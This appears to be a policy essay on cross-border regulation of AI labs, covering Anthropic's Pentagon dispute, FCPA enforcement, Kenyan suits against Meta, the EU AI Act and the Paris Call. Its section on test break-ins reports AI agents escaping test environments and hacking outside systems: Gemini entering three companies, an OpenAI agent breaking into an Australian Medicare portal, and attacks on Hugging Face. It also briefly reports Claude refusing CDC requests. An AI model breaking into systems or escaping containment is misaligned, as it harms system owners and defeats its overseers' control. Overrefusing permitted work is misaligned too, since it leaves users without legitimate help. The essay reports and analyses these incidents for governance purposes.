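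Still, Microsoft enforced its mass-surveillance ban against a foreign military without raising any question of extraterritorial jurisdiction, because a private company may generally choose its customers. "Microsoft is not a government or a country," Smith wrote. But the rule had the weaknesses of a private one, since Microsoft wrote it, investigated the customer and decided the case. Its first reviews cleared the customer. Smith credited the press with helping the later review and mentioned no regulator.

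The police force that hunted the dissident might well be this kind of customer, with a contract that limits what the supplier may read. If so, the lab could know less about the police than OpenAI knew about a few Russian ChatGPT users.

### A model on somebody else's network

By April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, arguing that the company was interfering in how the military could use its technology. Anthropic went to court. It told a federal appeals court in Washington that it loses access to Claude once the Defense Department deploys it (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company says it cannot see how the model is used and has no technical means of controlling it. Anthropic added that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

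Anthropic had an obvious reason to say this, because it was trying to show that it could not sabotage the military's systems. According to Newsday, the filing concerned classified networks. The claim is plausible for such networks, which governments separate from the internet to keep outsiders out.

In this case the customer was the lab's own home government, which could find out how it used the model. If the lab sold the same arrangement to a foreign intelligence agency, neither the lab nor Washington could normally see what the agency did. The separation that prevents a supplier from interfering with a customer's work also prevents it from stopping abuse it has discovered. A home state could require a lock that disables the model unless the lab renews access, but a foreign army is unlikely to depend on software that an American company can let expire. The home state has its best chance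 to prevent misuse before delivery, when it can still inspect the model and the contract or refuse a licence.

With open weights, the last opportunity to stop misuse comes even earlier, before publication. After that, the developer has no account to close and receives no record of requests. It can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. The home state will usually learn of misuse from victims, journalists or security researchers, not from the developer. Occasionally it may learn from another lab, because an operation that runs an open model for one task may use a hosted one for the next. For example, OpenAI learned from the Russian operators' reports to their superiors about a good deal of work done without ChatGPT.

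### Break-ins during testing

In 2026, AI models broke into outside computer systems during their developers' own work. No foreign customer was involved, and the people running the models could monitor them as closely as they liked. These cases therefore show how soon a lab notices that its model has harmed somebody when conditions for detection are fairly favorable.

| System entered | When | When the developer knew | How it came out |
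|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, by Google's Gemini | May | End of July | Press report in September |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, by an OpenAI agent | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September |
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI agents | July | Days later | Hugging Face told OpenAI |

An outside security firm, Irregular, was testing Gemini when the model got onto the open internet and hacked three companies. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the test was apparently set up wrongly and that Gemini reportedly took no information from the companies. Google learned of the intrusions about two months later and decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026).

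The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach a month later, to 18 July.

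OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It had recorded it internally by 12 August, but took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. It then sent an email at 2:42 a.m. to an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the country's AI Safety Institute and its senior cybersecurity officials did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email was sent.

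If OpenAI had called the right office on 10 September, it would have saved the government about nine days. According to the dates in the documents, OpenAI had already taken nearly twelve weeks to find the breach and report it. Australia's defences didn't help either. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cybersecurity agency, published a warning about the Hugging Face attack on 24 July, seven weeks before OpenAI told Australia about its own breach.

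The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister described the data as "not particularly sensitive". But Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken far too long. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that an Australian inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why the country's security agencies had missed the breach.

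### Who had to be told?

California's SB 53 does not seem to have required OpenAI to report the Australian breach. Pho reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the state considered even the Hugging Face attack to be below the law's reporting threshold. That attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, so a brief intrusion into a statistics portal probably wouldn't qualify either. New York's law, with its 72-hour deadline, had not yet taken effect. It is unclear whether OpenAI told any American agency about the Medicare breach before it emailed Services Australia.

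*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The following month, OpenAI announced its own framework for investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. The framework could shorten the next delay, but OpenAI would still decide what to disclose.

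A legal duty to warn could be simple. The home state could require a lab that finds its model has entered a foreign system to tell the system's owner and that country's cybersecurity authority within a few days. This rule would have eliminated most of the four-week delay between OpenAI's discovery and its email. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before the discovery. To do that, the state would have to require labs to monitor their tests more closely.

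California has meanwhile had to investigate with general powers. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was reportedly also investigating OpenAI and other developers.

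California Attorney General Bonta sued in November, under the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI's agents attacked or entered "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". If that phrase refers to the Medicare portal, it is stronger than the Australian government's description.

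No court has tested these claims. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to detail every incident it knows about, and of answering his subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He has subpoena power over a company based in his own state and still says he lacks a full list. A foreign government trying to learn whether it was among the victims would have to rely on OpenAI to tell it, or on whatever California eventually makes public.

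## Do home states want to restrain their companies abroad?

Part of California's suit against OpenAI concerns harm in other countries. Governments seldom take their own companies to court over harm abroad, and bribery is the main exception. The United States outlawed bribing foreign officials and had persuaded most other rich countries to do the same by the mid-2000s, when it began collecting billions of dollars from companies that had broken the law. In 2025 a new president decided that the law was hurting American business and told prosecutors to stop opening cases.

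### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments abroad. The aircraft maker Lockheed had secretly paid a Japanese prime minister. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA), which makes it a crime to offer a foreign official anything of value to win or keep business.

The act also requires companies with securities on American markets to keep accurate accounts and proper financial controls. Companies disguise bribes in their books, so prosecutors can often prove a false entry even when they can't prove who got the money.

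For two decades the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, brought only a few cases a year. Most of the evidence was abroad, and exporters complained that their foreign rivals could still pay bribes. The complaint was justified, since German companies could claim foreign bribes as a tax deduction until 1999. In 1988 Congress asked the president to seek a common rule through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The resulting 1997 convention requires each party to make foreign bribery a crime and to let the others review its enforcement.

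American enforcement then grew quickly, and foreign companies paid many of the largest penalties, so American exporters could no longer say that only Americans were punished. Siemens, a German engineering group, came under the act when it listed its shares in New York in 2001. In 2008 it pleaded guilty to breaking the accounting rules and paid $800 million to the American authorities, and roughly as much again in Germany.

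The convention did not make every government willing to act. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE, its largest defence company, after the Saudis threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The United States, which also had jurisdiction over BAE, did pursue the company, and in 2010 BAE paid $400 million there, partly for lying to the US government about its efforts to prevent bribery.

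There is fairly good evidence that companies changed their conduct. The political scientists Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam, using a method that concealed each manager's answer about bribery. Companies from countries in the convention bribed less after the OECD began tougher reviews of enforcement. In related work, they and their colleagues found signs that companies from countries outside the convention bribed more, so some of the bribery probably shifted to those companies instead of stopping.

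Hans Christensen, Mark Maffett and Thomas Rauter studied mines and oil fields in Africa. After the United States increased its enforcement of the FCPA, places where the mine or oil field's owner was subject to the law became brighter at night than comparable places. Economists treat brighter nights as a sign of growth. Nobody has found evidence this direct for the suits under the Alien Tort Statute.

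### The 2025 pause

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to open no new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) for 180 days unless the attorney general approved an exception. He said the government had been punishing Americans for "routine business practices in other nations". The order could not repeal the statute, and Arnold & Porter's *President Trump Presses Pause on FCPA Enforcement* (2025) noted the next day that bribery was still illegal. In April the department dropped its case against two former executives of Cognizant, an American technology company, whom it had accused of authorising a bribe in India.

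New guidelines in June 2025 ended the pause early. Under them, prosecutors were to concentrate on bribery linked to drug cartels, on threats to national security, and on schemes that had deprived identifiable American companies of business. Prosecutors would now use the act partly to protect American companies, although Congress had written it mainly to restrain them.

Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, argues that the pause, staff cuts and the reversal of some sanctions weakened American enforcement. The cases announced in late 2026 do little to contradict this. For example, a former sales manager at BizJet, an aircraft maintenance company, pleaded guilty on 30 October to conspiring to bribe officials in Latin America, but the case was an old one. The company had settled in 2012, and the manager was a fugitive until his arrest in Panama in May 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International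 Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*, 2026).

The following month the Justice Department announced its first case under the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, a 2023 law aimed at officials who demand bribes. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) warns that such cases could also draw attention to the companies that dealt with those officials.

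Other countries have kept enforcing rules against foreign bribery. Australian and Brazilian authorities resolved long-running investigations in October 2026, and Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that Europe will uphold the rules even without the United States. A shared treaty gives a restraint some protection when one government changes its policy, but less when that government was the most active enforcer.

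### Could the same approach work for AI?

Foreign bribery is a fairly clear offence. Almost every country forbids its own officials to take bribes, so a home state that punishes the payer is not imposing its values on anyone. There is no comparable offence for AI. A police force that uses a model to find an anonymous blogger may be obeying local law. France's vigilance law lost its fines because its duties were too vague to punish, and a statute that simply banned "misuse" would invite the same objection. Legislators could define a narrower offence, such as adapting a model to pick out members of a religious group for a security service.

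American prosecutors can demand a company's emails and bank records, and the FCPA's accounting rules help ensure that there are records to demand. California's attorney general says that subpoenas alone have not gotten him a full list of OpenAI's incidents. The closest AI equivalent of the accounting rules would be to penalize labs whose logs of high-risk customers' use are missing or false, even if nobody could prove the harm.

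Penalties would also have to rise. Siemens paid American authorities 800 times the maximum fine that California can impose on a lab for one violation of SB 53. Export control penalties are already closer to the right size.

The hardest condition to meet is that rivals be bound by similar laws. China never joined the OECD convention. It made bribing foreign officials a crime in 2011, but few prosecutions are publicly known. No treaty sets common limits on what AI companies may sell to foreign security services, and China, home to the American labs' main competitors, is the country least likely to sign one.

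An American law that covered companies listed in New York, as the FCPA does, would reach Alibaba and Baidu, which have long had shares there. It would not reach DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have no American listing, and it might lead Alibaba and Baidu to delist.

### Selling American AI

The US government says it wants to sell more American AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. Packages that the government selects can get diplomatic help and federal loans or guarantees. The order's stated purpose is to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

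The department asked industry for advice on the programme's design that October. In February 2026 the White House added a scheme to send Peace Corps volunteers with technical skills to help partner countries adopt American AI.

Companies in the programme must obey export controls, but Trump's order sets no conditions on how foreign governments treat the people they use the technology on. The programme could still become a tool of restraint, because a government that lends money for a sale can attach terms to the loan. Export credit agencies already attach terms on environmental damage. Washington could require a security ministry that buys a subsidised package to accept logging and outside inspection. This would not be an extraterritorial rule, because a buyer that dislikes the terms can refuse the loan.

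The usual argument against such terms is that the buyer will go to China. Exporters said the same about bribery before 1997, and the evidence from Vietnam suggests they were partly right. The argument is strong when the substitute is good and cheap. A police force that wants to sort intercepted messages can download a Chinese open-weight model for free, so an American refusal may change only whose model it uses. The argument is weaker when the buyer needs the best models, large-scale hosting or years of support, because fewer companies can supply those.

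It also applies much less to safety work that a lab builds into a model for all users. A hospital in Nairobi is unlikely to switch to a Chinese model because an American one has been better tested on drug doses.

Home states have been most willing to act when harm abroad might also reach them. Fear of cyberattacks prompted the Fable 5 order, and the Senate bill addresses catastrophic risks. A model that helps a friendly government jail a journalist poses no such danger to Americans, and the United States could lose a customer and some goodwill by stopping the sale.

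### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US government went further and penalised a lab for restricting how the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) could use Claude. The department had used a version of the model for national security work since March 2025, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but forbade "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

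That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what followed:

- On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
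- On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.
- On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation.

Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Its rival OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic held out and lost business to a rival, as one would expect from the argument about China, but both companies are based in San Francisco.

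### The government's argument

The government's best argument is that elected officials and the commanders under them should decide how the military fights, because they answer for it and a supplier's executives do not. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. A Pentagon official said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, a general would understandably object.

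The government also argued that nobody can inspect a model the way an engineer inspects hardware, so the military has to trust whoever trains it. Restrictions can also have unintended effects. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

These are good reasons to buy from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. They don't justify making contractors stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised an order to do so. The official who called Anthropic an unacceptable threat on 2 March wrote to Amodei two days later that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

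### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on defence systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert sabotage by an "adversary" | No |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

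In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that the government had given the company no fair chance to respond and had misused the 2010 law. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But the ruling protects a lab's speech more than the restrictions it places on the use of its AI. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

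The appeals court in Washington gave more weight to the military's judgment. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The 2018 act defines a supply chain risk partly as a risk that someone will "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its operation. The majority read both words as neutral, so the definition covers a supplier's actions whatever its motive.

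Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile actors. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Henderson's reading fits a law about sabotage better, because a buyer can see and decline an openly negotiated restriction.

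Neither court dealt with sales to foreign governments. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans, so it would not have helped the dissident. The limit on autonomous weapons mattered more to people abroad, since they are the most likely targets of American weapons.

The dispute gives labs a reason to hesitate before turning away a foreign police force, particularly if it belongs to an ally that is buying American AI with federal support. It does not prove that Washington would punish a lab for doing so. Anthropic told the appeals court that the decision leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

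Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on Anthropic's business with other agencies and with military contractors.

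## What can the countries where the models are used do?

A host state can make its own rules for what foreign AI companies offer its people, without waiting for the United States or China to restrain them. It usually has the authority to do this because the harm happens on its territory. Enforcing the rules is harder, since the companies' executives, servers and most of their money are in another country.

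### Brazil's fight with X

A host state can put heavy pressure on a foreign technology company, as Brazil did to the social network X in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to suspend accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation. X refused and closed its Brazilian office, saying he had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Moraes then ordered internet providers to block X across the country. He also froze the local bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet business also controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk. Within six weeks X had suspended the accounts, named a new representative and paid about $5 million in fines.

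Brazil's measures against X worked because the company had staff, money and millions of users there. A lab that serves a country entirely from California may have only users there. A data centre would give the host state something valuable to seize, but the lab often rents the machines from a cloud company and can delete its weights remotely.

Blocking a service works best when the company wants to return to the market. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI, which then had no office in the EU, withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and returned a month later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. In January 2025 DeepSeek told the same regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered a block, but determined users can get around a block with a VPN, as the Russian operators did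 with OpenAI's own ban on their country.

### A large market and a small one

The EU has about 450 million people, and since August 2026 its AI Act has given the European Commission powers over companies, including foreign ones, that provide general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue, its maximum fine would be roughly $390 million.

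These powers are too new to judge by results, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies can also put pressure on regulators by withholding models from the European market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

| | European Union | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Population | About 450 million | About 55 million |
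| Who contracts with local users of ChatGPT and Claude | Irish subsidiaries | The American companies |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the AI Act, whichever is greater | 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of turnover under the data protection act, whichever is lower |

Kenyan officials also have less freedom to block a service. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that in July the High Court struck down a law that let a state committee order internet providers to restrict websites without a judge's approval. The court found that the law violated freedom of expression. The ruling gives Kenya less leverage over a foreign lab, but the law would also have let officials cut off a chatbot whose answers embarrassed them.

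Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, is somewhere in between. After its consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million in 2024, Meta warned in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram. Both were still running in September 2026, when a Lagos judge held that Meta could not rely on its contract with users to profile them for advertising. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judge gave the company eight weeks to comply.

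A small state has more power over local businesses that build a foreign model into their services than over the model's developer. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* that such a state can punish these businesses without another government's help, whereas only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their rules against developers abroad. Kenya could, for example, require every hospital to test a medical chatbot on drug doses before offering it, and the hospitals would then press their supplier for a safer model. Such a rule would not have helped the patient in Nairobi, because she opened an account with the lab herself.

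### The Kenyan suits against Meta

Kenyan courts have ruled in three suits that they can hear claims against Meta, although the company says it is not registered in Kenya and does not operate there. Nothias traces all three in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi for the contractor Sama, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking and poor working conditions. In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta's American and Irish companies from the case, partly because Meta offered its products in Kenya and earned advertising revenue there.

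In March 2023, after Meta had decided to end Sama's work, 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal. A judge treated Meta as the moderators' true employer, partly because they had used Facebook's own software to do their work. Meta lost its appeal on jurisdiction in September 2024. AP reported that the moderators were seeking $1.6 billion.

Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan legal group, the Katiba Institute, brought the third suit in December 2022. They say Facebook's algorithm amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. One of them, Abrham Meareg, is the son of a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in 2021 after Facebook posts had called for his death. The claimants' demands include about $2.4 billion for victims and changes to the algorithm, according to Katiba Institute's *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025). Meta argued that its terms of service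 required users to bring such claims in the United States.

The High Court rejected that argument in April 2025. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the judge relied on the fact that Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed their petition. Sama stopped doing that work three months later. On this reasoning, a lab that never hired anyone in Kenya might fall outside the court's jurisdiction. The ruling in Motaung's case reaches further, because a lab that sells subscriptions to Kenyans also earns revenue in Kenya.

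Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its rulings in both moderators' cases, according to Capital News' *Kenya* (2026). *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that campaigners were still calling for compensation in November. The High Court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence in the Ethiopian case on 12 November, nearly four years after the suit began. Another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

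### Collecting the money

A claimant who wins against Meta in Nairobi may find few assets there to seize. The court could order Kenyan businesses that owe Meta for advertising to pay the claimant instead, but collecting $1 billion that way would take a long time. The claimant would probably have to go to California to enforce the judgment.

Under a California statute, a judge can recognise a foreign money judgment, which lets the winner collect from the company's American accounts without proving the case again. The statute does not cover fines or orders to do something, so nobody could use it to make Meta change its algorithm. A judge may also refuse recognition if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the company, or if the case went ahead despite an agreement to settle the dispute elsewhere. The lab could raise such an agreement against the patient, because its terms require her to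 take disputes to an arbitrator or a court in San Francisco.

The largest attempt to collect on such a judgment failed. Ecuadorian villagers won a judgment of about $9.5 billion against the oil company Chevron over pollution in the Amazon, but Chevron had no assets in Ecuador. In 2014 a federal judge in New York found that the villagers' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud, and barred them from profiting from it in the United States. Courts in Canada, Brazil and Argentina also declined to enforce it. A Kenyan judgment won honestly should have a better chance, but the home state's courts would still decide whether and how far to enforce it.

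### Contradictory orders

A lab can usually obey two governments by following the stricter rule, but not when one government demands what the other forbids. For example, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask for access to a model to test it. If the US government issued another order like the one against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the lab would need an American licence to give European officials that access, because they are foreign nationals.

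Some governments have *blocking statutes*, which forbid companies to obey certain foreign laws. The EU's dates from 1996 and covers a short list of American sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to the list. Most large European companies left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in America. The list did not include the export control law behind the June order. Even if it had, Anthropic's Irish subsidiary could hardly have kept Fable 5 running once its parent in San Francisco had switched the model off.

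A blocking statute is more useful to a home state that wants to shield its companies from foreign regulators. China has had blocking rules since 2021, and in May 2026 the Conflict of Laws blog reported that a Chinese regulation against improper foreign jurisdiction had blocked the EU from getting data. If the European Commission demanded DeepSeek's test records, China might forbid the company to hand them over.

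The United States relies more on trade threats. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In December his trade representative named Mistral among the European companies that could face restrictions if the EU did not change its policies. The EU can withstand some of this pressure, but a country like Kenya would find it much harder to fine an American lab if the United States might retaliate against Kenyan exporters.

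### Rules made by somebody else's government

Home-state rule has a democratic problem, because people in Nairobi have to live with the rules that the US or Chinese government makes for a model but can't vote for either one. The home state may also focus on the wrong risks. California's SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, so it is little use to someone whose chatbot gives poor medical advice in Swahili.

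Supporters of home-state regulation reply that many host states can't protect their people alone, and some don't want to. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. The dissident's case is worse. His own government tortured him, so he would have no protection if host states alone could regulate the lab.

So the objection is strong against giving a home state the power to decide which foreigners may use a model, or what they may learn from it about Tiananmen, because that power takes a good deal from them. It is weak against a rule that a lab must not serve known torturers, since that rule takes nothing from the people it protects, though the police would object.

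### Reactions to the June shutdown

European politicians reacted to the shutdown within hours. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis) collects responses from across French politics. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesperson said the events illustrated Europe's need for more technological sovereignty. In India, the head of an alliance of more than 75 startups argued that countries need models trained, hosted and governed at home (Kohli, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*).

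Christakis doubts that the order was aimed at Europe. The administration reportedly asked Anthropic first to withdraw the models for everyone, and he thinks it singled out foreigners only because export law works that way. He also calls it counterproductive for European hospitals and banks to give up the best tools for finding their own security flaws. But he agrees that the dependence is real, and criticises the administration for not consulting its allies or even warning them.

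The wish for independence predates the order. In November 2025, the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) announced a call for mid-sized economies to cooperate on advanced models or face a choice between "dependence and weakness". Building an advanced model takes years and a great deal of money, and a French model trained on Nvidia's chips would still depend on American export policy. Open-weight models offer quicker protection. A bank that keeps a copy of a strong one, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on its own machines can keep working through any future shutdown.

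A home state that uses its power to cut off access therefore probably does weaken that power, though slowly. Talking about switching suppliers is easier than doing it, and most users will stay with the best model they can get. The customers that most fear an interruption, such as ministries, banks and armies, are the most likely to leave. China's restrictions on imports of Nvidia's H20 chip are consistent with this.

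The loss would also affect safety, because a foreign ministry that moves from a hosted American model to downloaded weights is no longer covered by the lab's safeguards and monitoring. Safety rules that apply equally to users everywhere give foreigners much less reason to switch.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a joint declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states and nine companies. It added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitted the Japanese lab Sakana AI.

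The United States and China, the governments most able to compel the leading labs, did not sign the Paris Call. Neither did Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The declaration touches on several gaps that host states face. Governments recognise a need for clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", and developers commit to being able to shut down models within their control. But developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On incidents, the signatories only recognise the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The French safety group CeSIA rightly says the declaration lacks teeth. Nothing in it would have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia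 about the Medicare breach any sooner.

Shared enforcement would need more specific promises. A lab would have a fixed number of days to warn any country its model had harmed. A regulator in Nairobi would need a counterpart in the home state that had to answer its requests and could demand the lab's records. Home-state courts would have to enforce foreign fines as well as damages, and outsiders would have to review whether each government was keeping its promises, as they do under the OECD's bribery convention. Unless the United States and China joined, most of these rules would not apply where the largest labs have their headquarters.

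The other states could still act together when they buy models and write technical standards. Hacker and colleagues favour standards because standards bodies usually give each country one vote, so Kenya's vote would count as much as America's. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects pressure for groups of like-minded countries to harmonise their rules, but also conflicting national interests that get in the way. The Paris signatories could test this with little effort by agreeing that none of their ministries or public hospitals will buy a model from a lab that conceals serious incidents.
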